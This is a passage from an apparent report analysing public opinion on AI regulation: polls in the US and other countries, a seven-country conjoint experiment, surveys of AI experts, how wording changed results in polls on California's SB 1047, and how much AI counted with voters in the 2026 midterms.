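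Support for regulation seems to have risen too. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share who thought the government wasn't doing enough grew from 69% to 74% over the same 11 months. If the two polls were equally precise, that increase is only slightly larger than chance could easily explain. Navigator found a similar rise, from 60% in December 2025 to 66% the following October, which makes the increase more believable than either pollster's result would alone.

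Pew's polls suggest that public concern about AI rose at about the same time as political attention to it. Concern was steady from 2021 to 2022, before most politicians paid much attention to advanced AI, and rose in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the Senate hearing. Overall concern then stayed the same, even though American states passed about three times as many AI laws in 2025 as in 2023.

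Several explanations fit this pattern. The warnings from researchers and politicians may have alarmed the public. Politicians may have been responding to voters' worries. Or ChatGPT may have alarmed both groups independently by showing them what AI could do. An annual survey can't show whether concern rose in the weeks before or after the pause letter.

More frequent surveys would help establish the order of events but not the cause, since the same news reached voters and politicians at the same time. Researchers could learn more by showing the warnings to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers. But this would measure how people react to warnings now, after years of hearing about AI, and people in early 2023 might have reacted more strongly.

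The later rise among young adults probably has a different cause, since it came mostly after 2024. Over the next two years, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs grew from 61% to 73%. Worry about jobs is therefore a plausible reason for their growing concern, although Pew didn't test whether the same people became more worried about both jobs and AI.

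## Surveys across countries and among experts

People in Britain, Germany and the United States clearly prefer AI rules that put safety ahead of innovation, while people in China and India are close to indifferent. Lundgren and Tallberg report these results in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a December 2025 experiment that asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical rules.

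### How the experiment worked

Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Three features of the proposals varied at random:

- **Aim:** to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation.
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

People picked the proposal they preferred from each pair and then rated both from 1 to 7. This design, called a conjoint experiment, separates preferences that an ordinary question would mix together. Suppose a woman always picks the government's proposal, whatever its aim. About half of the government proposals she sees aim at safety and half at innovation, so her choices favour neither aim. If safety still comes out ahead across thousands of people, the aim must have made the difference.

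People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal if it aimed for safety rather than innovation. Having the government rather than technology firms as its author added 2.9 points, as did making it international rather than national, so the aim mattered about four times as much as either of these features.

The figure of 12.5 points understates how often safety won a direct contest. In three out of seven pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. In the other four out of seven, the gap was

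12.5 × 7/4 = 21.9 points

People therefore chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time. By the same calculation, they chose the government over technology firms, and international rules over national ones, only 52 to 53% of the time.

But proposals that aimed to promote innovation also scored above the midpoint of the seven-point scale. A safety aim raised a proposal's average rating by only 0.2 points. People generally agreed that AI requires regulation, with average scores from 4.8 out of 7 in India to 5.6 in China.

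### How the countries differed

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people picked a proposal. An asterisk marks a result that isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
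| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The Chinese result for safety has a p-value of 0.072. If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. India's p-value was also just above the 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

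The average gap of 12.5 points gives each country about the same weight. Weighting by population would reduce it to about 5 points, because nearly four fifths of the people in these seven countries live in China or India. It is fair to conclude that most people in most of these countries prefer safety, but not that there is a strong worldwide preference for it.

Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look to companies when their state is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference between the two, which fits the nearly even split in the Fox News poll on working with other countries.

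This preference for national rules is awkward for supporters of an international limit on AI development, since such a limit would depend above all on the United States and China. But people who prefer national rules wouldn't necessarily oppose an international agreement. Nobody in the experiment had to say whether they would accept a national limit if foreign companies faced none.

Lundgren and Tallberg also used the results to predict how often people would choose each combination of features. They predicted that Americans would choose a proposal combining safety, government authority and international rules 60% of the time, and one combining innovation, self-regulation and national rules 40% of the time. They think the second combination best describes the American approach.

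The White House accord, which came nine months after the survey, arguably fits a third combination of safety, self-regulation and national rules. Under the formula, this combination scores 57% among Americans, almost as high as the most popular one. On this evidence, Americans care much more about whether a rule aims at safety than about who writes it.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

The participants were volunteers from online panels. The survey company, Dynata, set quotas for age, gender and education, but still found too few people with little schooling in some countries. Only 5% of the Indian sample were in the lowest education group and 58% were in the highest. To correct for this, the company gave some Indian respondents more than 17 times the average weight.

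The design effect of such uneven weights is roughly 1 plus the square of their standard deviation. Dividing the number of Indian respondents by it gives

2,060 ÷ (1 + 2.39²) = 307

After weighting, the Indian sample is about as precise as one of 307 equally weighted people, and the American sample as one of about 1,900. India's 3-point safety preference could easily be several points larger or smaller. Without the weights, the safety preferences in both India and China become statistically significant, but well-educated Indians are then overrepresented. Weighting also can't reveal the views of people without internet access.

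An attention check told participants to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 39% failed it. The preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed, so inattention probably weakened the measured preferences.

The preference for government over companies is less secure than the average suggests. Compared with the first set of proposals people saw, it was 4.0 points larger in the second set and 2.9 points larger in the third. That works out to only about half a point in the first set. Some people may have formed the preference while answering the questions. The preference for safety didn't change significantly with the order.

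The proposals were also hypothetical and brief. Each set began with a balanced description of AI's benefits and risks, but no proposal specified how much growth or military advantage people would give up for safety, and none concerned the training of frontier models. The experiment is good evidence of what people want AI rules to achieve, but weak evidence that they support any particular limit on development.

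### Concern and excitement in other countries

Larger surveys of attitudes cover more countries but don't make people choose between policies. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries that spring its question about concern and excitement. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited, according to Pew's *Concern and excitement about AI*. About half were more concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece.

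The polling company Ipsos asks separately whether products and services that use AI make people excited or nervous, so a person can say yes to both. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covers 32 countries, found that the two feelings are now almost equally common and often occur in the same people. Britons were more nervous than average (62% compared with 50%), and only 29% were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. This matches the experiment, where the British had the strongest preference for safety.

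The timing is similar to that in Pew's American polls. Ipsos found that attitudes changed suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, and have changed little since. Some of the change was in AI's favor. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the Ipsos data, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks grew in many countries between 2022 and 2025.

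None of these questions measures support for rules, but a German government survey in June 2023 came closer. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,506 people aged 14 or over and asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI. They also asked whether the EU's planned regulation was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the answers in *Understanding support for AI regulation* and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people considered the EU's plans adequate and on which parties they intended to vote for. In the seven-country experiment, left-right ideology made little difference to people's choices. But Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and welfare, so party loyalty may affect views of AI rules even where economic beliefs don't.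 The gaps between Democrats and Republicans in American polls also suggest this.

Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, more people trusted their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. In an earlier survey of 30 countries, 54% of respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore need other countries' involvement to win trust abroad.

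One survey seems to show less caution. Ipsos (2026) reports that people in a 21-country study published in January 2026 preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. Google paid for the study and has an interest in that answer. The question is also about a different choice, because someone can accept AI replacing old industries and still want companies to make it safe.

### Are richer countries more cautious?

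A common explanation for these differences is that people in poorer countries hope AI will bring growth, while people in richer ones have more to lose. The experiment gives this some support, since the three high-income countries in the sample had the strongest preferences for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that hopes of growth explain the weak preferences for safety in China and India.

A 2025 study of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that about three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with about two in five in advanced ones. Ipsos likewise finds more nervousness about AI in Europe and North America, and more excitement in Asia and Latin America.

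But a country's wealth doesn't reliably predict its attitudes toward AI. South Korea is rich, yet only 16% of its people were more concerned than excited, compared with 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) lists Singapore, which is also rich, among the most optimistic countries. Brazil is much poorer than the United States but about as concerned. South Africa and China belong to the same World Bank income group, but the preference for safety was 14.2 points in South Africa and 1.3 in China.

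Expected economic benefits may explain attitudes to AI better than wealth does. Ipsos found that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those where most people thought it would help the economy. This could also explain why some rich countries are enthusiastic, if their people expect to profit from AI. However, the causation may run the other way, because people who already like AI may be quicker to believe it will make their country richer.

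In the experiment, people preferred safety more strongly if they saw AI as a risk, thought its effects were unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. Lundgren and Tallberg had registered these predictions in advance. But they did not randomly vary people's beliefs, so the results can't show that seeing AI as more dangerous makes people prefer safety more strongly.

Optimism and support for regulation can also go together. Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, and they gave regulation its highest average score. Part of that score may come from how they use rating scales, since they rated every kind of proposal higher than other respondents did.

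### What AI experts think

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, most of whom it found through AI conferences, many of the same questions. The experts were far more hopeful. 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. This agreement makes it less likely that the public's preference for caution simply reflects a lack of knowledge.

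*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI systems that can perceive and feel, for example by experiencing pleasure or pain. The two groups made similar forecasts. The median researcher saw a 25% chance that such a system would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100, while the public's medians were 30% and 60%.

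They disagreed about what to do:

| Statement about AI systems with subjective experience | Public who agreed | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| Governments should regulate now | 66% | 41% |
| Such systems are more dangerous to humanity than others | 59% | 46% |
| Developers should never choose to build them | 41% | 17% |

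Each respondent saw half of the survey's 14 statements on this subject, so each percentage comes from roughly 410 members of the public or 290 researchers. The 25-point gap on regulation has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Both groups wanted safeguards now, and large majorities of both rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems. Neither group had a majority in favour of a government ban. Two thirds of the researchers opposed one, while 41% of the public were against it and 31% were in favour.

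Since the forecasts were similar, the public's support for stricter rules doesn't seem to come from expecting these systems much sooner than researchers do. Researchers may think the systems are less dangerous, or they may give more weight to the research that a rule would prevent. They also have a personal stake, because the rules would restrict their own field. The survey can't show which of these reasons explains the difference in support.

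It also provides little evidence about how much safety work AI companies should do on ordinary models. The statement about safeguards didn't specify the harm or who might suffer it, so one respondent may have been thinking of dangerous machines and another of machines suffering.

### Elites and everyone else

Well-off professionals put less weight on safety than other people. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who were highly educated, had a high income and worked in a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who met none of these criteria. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker. Its preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger, and the two groups didn't differ significantly on international rules.

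These elites are not AI experts, and knowing more about AI doesn't seem to explain the gap. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else. Elites also aren't hostile to regulation, since across the whole sample, people with more education and higher incomes agreed more strongly that AI requires it.

The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and part of the gap may come from where the elite respondents live. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample counted as high-income, compared with about 13% in Britain, Germany and the United States. The elite group therefore probably contains many Indians and Chinese, whose preference for safety was weak regardless of class. Chinese respondents also had by far the strongest preference for government authority. Lundgren and Tallberg don't report adjusting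 for country. Comparing elites with other people in the same country would show how much of the gap remains.

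## Questions that name the cost of caution

Most Americans still choose caution when a pollster tells them it may slow AI development or end the country's lead over China. Their support for particular rules depends more on how the question is worded. In 2024, one poll found 59% in favour of a California bill and another found 28%, because the two polls described the bill differently.

### Safety against speed

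In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful and rapid AI development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a similar question that Gallup asked in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American competitiveness. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll, and TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute. The options below are paraphrases.

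| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, via TIME | A careful approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| Axios Harris, via The Daily Beast | Businesses get AI right, even if progress is slower | Businesses advance quickly, even if they make mistakes | 77% to 23% |
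| Gallup, via Vigers and Lall | The government keeps rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | AI develops as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% to 9%, with 11% unsure |
| Fox News | Careful development to manage potential risks to the US | Rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |

Gallup's majority is the largest, since among people with an opinion it was

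80 ÷ (80 + 9) = 90%

One reason may be that Gallup's fast option meant giving up rules on data security as well as AI safety, so someone worried only about hackers stealing their bank details might still have chosen the rules.

The other questions also gave people reasons to be cautious. Few people want businesses to make mistakes, and a voter hostile to China could pick the careful approach in the AI Policy Institute's question to keep dangerous tools from adversaries. The Fox News question gave a reason for each option, but voters had to infer that careful development might let China get ahead.

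The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 and asked about stricter AI rules even if they might cause the United States to lose its lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred the stricter rules. Republicans were less keen than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In March 2025, the company had described the drawback as making American companies less competitive, and most voters in each party still wanted stricter rules.

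Mentioning China may affect older people more than younger ones. In the Axios Harris poll, which asked only about mistakes and delay, 91% of baby boomers preferred the slower approach, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. When a Fox News poll gave staying ahead of China as the reason to hurry, voters under 30 were more likely to choose caution than those aged 65 or over. The polls also differed in other ways, so the mention of China is only one possible explanation for the reversal.

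None of the pollsters told people how much they would have to give up. Slower progress could mean a two-week delay to a chatbot or a two-year delay to a cancer drug, and people who accept the first might refuse the second.

### Wanting to be safe and ahead

As the CBS News poll showed, Americans can want AI to slow down, but not stop, and still want to stay ahead of China. Gallup found a similar combination. In the survey where 80% wanted to keep safety rules at the expense of speed, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Even if these two groups overlapped as little as possible, the share of people who gave both answers was at least

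80 + 79 − 100 = 59%

These answers are consistent, because people can want America to lead in AI and still object to skipping safety measures to get there. When asked about American leadership, respondents could say they wanted a lead without giving anything up for it, but they had to choose when asked about rules.

People may also doubt that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead, or they may expect China to slow down too. They don't seem to think the country has a comfortable lead. Only 12% told Gallup that it was moving ahead of others in AI, while 34% said it was keeping pace, 22% said it was falling behind and 32% were unsure.

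Some Americans also care much more than others about a US lead in AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34% thought it somewhat important, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. The first two groups total 77%, close to Gallup's 79%, but nearly half of the people in them chose only "somewhat".

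In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people gave high priority to human control of AI. About half said promoting innovation was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times. These ratings fit the forced-choice results, because most people put control above the AI race.

Opponents of regulation can still get large majorities by asking only about China. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, a technology trade group, 69% of voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI. Many of the same people would probably have said they were concerned about unsafe AI too if the pollster had asked, and a question about only one danger can't show how people would weigh it against another.

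### Mandatory standards, a ban or no rules

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll relied heavily on forced-choice questions, which make people pick between two stated options. Its main questions compared three policies:

- **No regulation:** developers face no new requirements, and users bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Guardrails:** developers must add safety and security measures to their most advanced models, including safeguards against bioweapons and against AI evading human control.
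- **A ban:** nobody may build AI more powerful than today's until research shows that it would be safe.

Guardrails beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and the ban by 66% to 21%. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

The AI Policy Institute says in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that it paired each option in most of its policy questions with the strongest objection to it. Its published questionnaire shows that these three questions included no such objections. They described the dangers guardrails would prevent but didn't mention that guardrails might slow innovation or raise costs, or that a ban might hold back medical research. The 78% therefore measures support for guardrails when the question mentions no drawbacks.

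Earlier questions may have helped too. If the institute asked its questions in the published order, people had already read about AI-assisted bioweapons twice and said whether they agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk.

Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. While 63% chose a ban over no regulation, only 21% chose one over guardrails. Anyone whose first choice is a ban should pick it over guardrails, so most of the 63% must have had a different first choice.

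The institute found the same pattern with data centres. Using identical wording each time, it asked people about keeping new data centres out of their community. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative was one whose AI systems had to meet safety and other standards.

Asking people only whether they agree with a statement can exaggerate support for stopping development even more. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. This position is close to a conditional ban, but the question didn't offer guardrails as another way to keep control.

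### When the question includes an objection

The AI Policy Institute did include objections in other questions. For each proposal below, people read a short argument from supporters and another from opponents:

| Proposal | Opponents' argument | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required safety tests before release | Slower innovation and too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Required cybersecurity for advanced AI | Costly compliance and slower development | 70% | 14% |
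| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation and government control over products | 65% | 19% |
| Government tests for national security risks | Too much government influence and slower American development | 59% | 23% |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | Foreign influence and slower progress while China carries on without restrictions | 55% | 26% |

All five proposals kept majority support. Warnings about red tape don't seem to have made much difference. After reading one, 65% supported a formal review, and in a question without such a warning, 65% preferred a required review to a voluntary one.

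Shared international standards had the weakest support, and this was the only one of the five questions that included a warning that China might carry on without restrictions. Republicans supported them by 49% to 33% and independents by 60% to 16%. But we can't tell how much of the weakness was due to the warning, since some people dislike international agreements anyway.

Responses to another question suggest that foreign competition alone doesn't eliminate support for safety rules. People read that some leaders wanted the government to help American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, while some officials feared national security risks. They preferred focusing on safety review rather than AI opportunity by 69% to 19%.

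The institute reports that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and presents this as evidence that most people still support oversight when the wording changes. But the questions also differed in the policies they described. A cleaner test would describe the same policy to everyone and show the objection to only a random half.

### Two polls on one California bill

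Polls on California's SB 1047, the bill on large AI models that Governor Newsom vetoed, show how far wording can change a result. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that opposed the bill, promoted a poll by the company Bold Decision, reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) reports a rival poll from a month earlier.

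| | Bold Decision | AI Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9–12 August 2024 | 9 July 2024 |
| Sample | 1,005 likely California voters | 1,000 Californians |
| Question just before | How important is it for California to lead in AI, which could bring $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs? | None |
| What the bill would do | Create a state agency to decide how companies can develop AI, and potentially make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobey "state bureaucrats" | Require developers of advanced AI to run safety tests, and make them liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions |
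| Argument for the bill | None | Future AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so California must make sure developers take precautions |
| Argument against the bill | Companies might leave, taking investment and jobs with them | Supporters are fearmongering, and the bill would harm innovation, create red tape, drive companies away and hit small and open-source developers hardest |
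| Support | 28% | 59% |
| Oppose | 46% | 20% |
| Neutral or not sure | 26% | 22% |

The opposing argument alone doesn't explain the difference between the polls. People in both polls read that companies might leave California, and the AI Policy Institute's respondents saw more objections than Bold Decision's. But Bold Decision left out the case for the bill and never mentioned safety tests or catastrophic harm.

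The question also described the bill misleadingly. The bill's $100 million threshold for training costs was above the estimated cost of any known model at the time, as The American Prospect notes, so small startups were very unlikely to face its fines. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called the question a "push poll", a poll designed to change opinions instead of measuring them. The chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language.

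The AI Policy Institute's wording wasn't neutral either, because it left out the new state agency. Later in the same survey, the institute asked about eight parts of the bill separately. The agency was the least popular, with 53% support, compared with 74% for requiring safety measures.

The most useful poll was in September, when the institute wrote its questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. Their description of the bill included the audits, the state board and possible lawsuits by the attorney general. They told people that opponents feared the bill would harm open-source AI and so concentrate power in the AI industry, and that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62% of likely California voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

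Groups that backed the bill got higher figures by leaving out the opposing argument. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) and Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) both described required safety tests and gave examples of disasters that the bill might prevent. The results line up closely with which arguments people read:

| Arguments in the question | Poll | Support | Oppose |
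|---|---|---|---|
| For the bill only | David Binder Research, May, California | 77% | no figure |
| For the bill only | Economic Security Project Action, September, national | 78% | 12% |
| Both sides | AI Policy Institute, July, California | 59% | 20% |
| Both sides, written with a critic | AI Policy Institute, September, California | 62% | 25% |
| Against the bill only | Rosenblatt, August, California | 28% | 46% |

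About six in ten Californians probably supported the bill after a brief account of both sides. Many of these opinions were probably weak. In the July poll, 22% weren't sure whether they supported the bill, but 34% weren't sure whether Newsom should sign it.

Economic Security Project Action didn't offer "not sure" as an answer to this question, and 80% wanted Newsom to sign the bill while 20% wanted him to reject it. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 52% wanted him to sign it and 14% wanted a veto. Among those with an opinion, the share who wanted him to sign was

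52 ÷ (52 + 14) = 79%

So the two polls agree almost exactly once we leave out the people who weren't sure.

### What people say after learning more

Some pollsters gave people more information during the survey and then asked again. In the David Binder poll, support for SB 1047 rose from 77% to 82% after people read about the bill's main provisions. But the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the poll, and hearing more from one side usually increases support for that side.

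The poll written with Dean Ball is more informative because its later questions added arguments and endorsements from both sides:

| Question | Supporters' side | Opponents' side | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill | 62% | 25% | 37 points |
| Whose arguments people agreed with | 54% | 28% | 26 points |
| Whom people agreed with after reading who was on each side | 48% | 33% | 15 points |

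The second question added the arguments that lawmakers should deal with current harms first and leave long-term risks to the national government. The third listed Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters of the bill, and Nancy Pelosi and many startups as opponents. The lead shrank by more than half but didn't disappear. These were three different questions, so some people who agreed with Pelosi's side may still have supported the bill.

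Information about China can also change opinions. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same question before and after people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Afterwards, 33% preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group called a 14% increase (from 19%, if it meant percentage points). Two thirds still didn't choose the fastest development.

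The group also found that 74% of Americans didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. People who share this doubt can support safety rules at home but oppose an international limit, because they expect only their own country to obey it.

When a pollster repeats a question after giving people new information, they may guess which answer the information is meant to produce. Assigning the information at random avoids this, because each person answers only once. The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg used random assignment, but it varied a rule's aim and who made it, not what people would give up for it.

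Answers given after reading one paragraph are also weak evidence of informed opinion. In a citizens' jury or a deliberative poll, people study a subject, question experts and discuss it, and deliberative polls measure opinions before and after. Someone who spent a weekend studying SB 1047 might have supported it more firmly or changed their mind, and the short surveys on the bill can't show which was more likely.

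### Which preferences hold

Americans strongly prefer safety over speed when a poll question mentions slower progress as a consequence, and a majority still do when the consequence is that the US might lose its lead to China. Most people also support required safety tests after reading a fair version of the objections, even one that a critic helped write. This is good evidence that Americans want a binding rule on AI developers, but not that they would accept a long delay or a large economic loss.

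Support for a ban on more powerful AI is much less secure. A majority of respondents choose a ban over no regulation, but only about a fifth of respondents choose it when they can have guardrails instead. Support for international standards is also fairly weak, at 55% in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

People's preference for federal or state AI rules depends on whether they expect Congress to act. In the Bold Decision poll, 51% of Californians thought the federal government should handle AI safety and 25% preferred the states. But in the poll written with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Nationally, 75% of voters told TechNet they wanted a single national policy, but only 16% in the AI Policy Institute's poll would bar states from regulating AI. The most popular answer in that poll, at 50%,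 was to let states regulate until Congress passes a law.

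## Elections and priorities: how much AI counts with voters

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, 44% of American voters said AI was very important to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). A voter who wants stricter AI rules may therefore choose a candidate who opposes them, because she prefers that candidate's plans for prices or healthcare.

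An issue's salience is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. When salience is low, a large majority can have little political effect. Suppose 70% of voters want stricter AI rules and 30% don't, but only 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over it. A candidate who backs the rules gains

0.70 × 2% = 1.4% of voters

and loses

0.30 × 10% = 3% of voters

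The candidate ends up with fewer votes by siding with the majority. If hardly anyone on either side would switch votes, politicians can pass or block rules without much fear of voters, and lobbyists may have more influence.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

Almost nobody mentions AI when pollsters ask an open-ended question about the country's most important problem. In July 2026, less than 0.5% of respondents named "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI (Gallup, 2026). The next two readings in Gallup's running table were 1%.

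But open-ended questions make most issues look small. Only 3% named healthcare in the newest of those readings, yet Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that it was one of voters' top three priorities for the midterms, along with the economy and the Iran war. People who care about an issue may still think another problem is worse, so a result of 1% for AI doesn't mean that the other 99% are indifferent to it.

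When people choose from a list, AI does better but still ranks fairly low. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) placed it 29th of 39 issues, though its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the previous year. In October, it came 11th of the 16 issues on Pew Research Center's list:

| Issue | All voters | Supporters of Republican candidates | Supporters of Democratic candidates |
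|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Healthcare | 68% | 53% | 82% |
| Immigration | 59% | 72% | 53% |
| Abortion | 46% | 43% | 49% |
| Gun policy | 45% | 54% | 40% |
| AI | 44% | 34% | 54% |
| How large a role the federal government should have | 43% | 57% | 35% |
| Environment and climate | 41% | 15% | 66% |

Each figure is the share who called the issue very important to their vote. AI was within two points of abortion and gun policy, issues on which some Americans have based their votes for decades. But someone can call ten issues very important, and the question doesn't show which one they would put first if the issues conflicted.

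AI ranked ninth among Democratic voters and 12th among Republican voters. Part of the 20-point gap between them may have little to do with AI, because Democratic voters rated 12 of the 16 issues higher than Republican voters did.

### Data centres in the midterms

Campaign arguments about AI were often about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Garekar (2026) reported in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states* that Paige Cognetti, a Democrat running for a House seat in Pennsylvania, compared data centres in an advert to earlier companies that had "taken what they wanted" and left a mess behind. Two winning Democrats, Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race and Gina Hinojosa in the race for governor of Texas, also made data centres central to their campaigns.

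*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports from the network's exit poll that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed having one built in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats.

The same exit poll also shows the limits of that opposition. Most Republicans didn't want a data centre nearby either, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, even though their party's president strongly supported building data centres.

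Other evidence suggests that other issues mattered more to voters. In the CNN voter poll described in Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, 98% of people who voted for Democratic House candidates disapproved of Trump. Asked to pick the nation's top issue, 47% of them chose democracy and 36% the economy, a total of 83%. AI wasn't on the list, so the poll can't show how many would have picked it.

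The Cook Political Report polled 37 swing districts before the election and found that 63% opposed a local data centre and 28% favoured one. Its editor-in-chief, Amy Walter, nevertheless thought voters saw the election as a verdict on Trump and on the whole political system, according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*.

### What votes can show about one issue

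A vote for a candidate combines opinions on dozens of subjects, so it is poor evidence about any one of them. Ballot measures are much better evidence because people vote on a single proposal. Voters approved limits on data centres or related construction in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers. The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio.

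The count includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage, so not every vote was directly about data centres. Measures also tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents are already well organised. Even so, 40 wins out of 41 is strong evidence that people will vote for such limits as well as support them in polls.

Opposition to data centres is weak evidence that voters want safer AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked for their reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.

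The researchers also argue that the issue helped Democrats. Opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, and opposition was still associated with voting Democratic after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics. But this was a survey of voting intentions, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who disliked Trump might have turned against data centres because he praised them.

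An election fought over safety rules for frontier models would be more relevant to the alignment tax, and the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan came close to being one. One candidate, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's safety law for large AI developers as a state assemblyman. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the AI industry, made him its first target.

But even this primary couldn't measure support for Bores's law. Several Democrats were running, so a voter who liked the law could prefer another candidate's experience or views on housing, and a voter who had never heard of it could choose Bores for similar reasons. Researchers would learn more by interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign to see whether those who heard about his AI record became more likely to support him.

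### Campaign spending on AI

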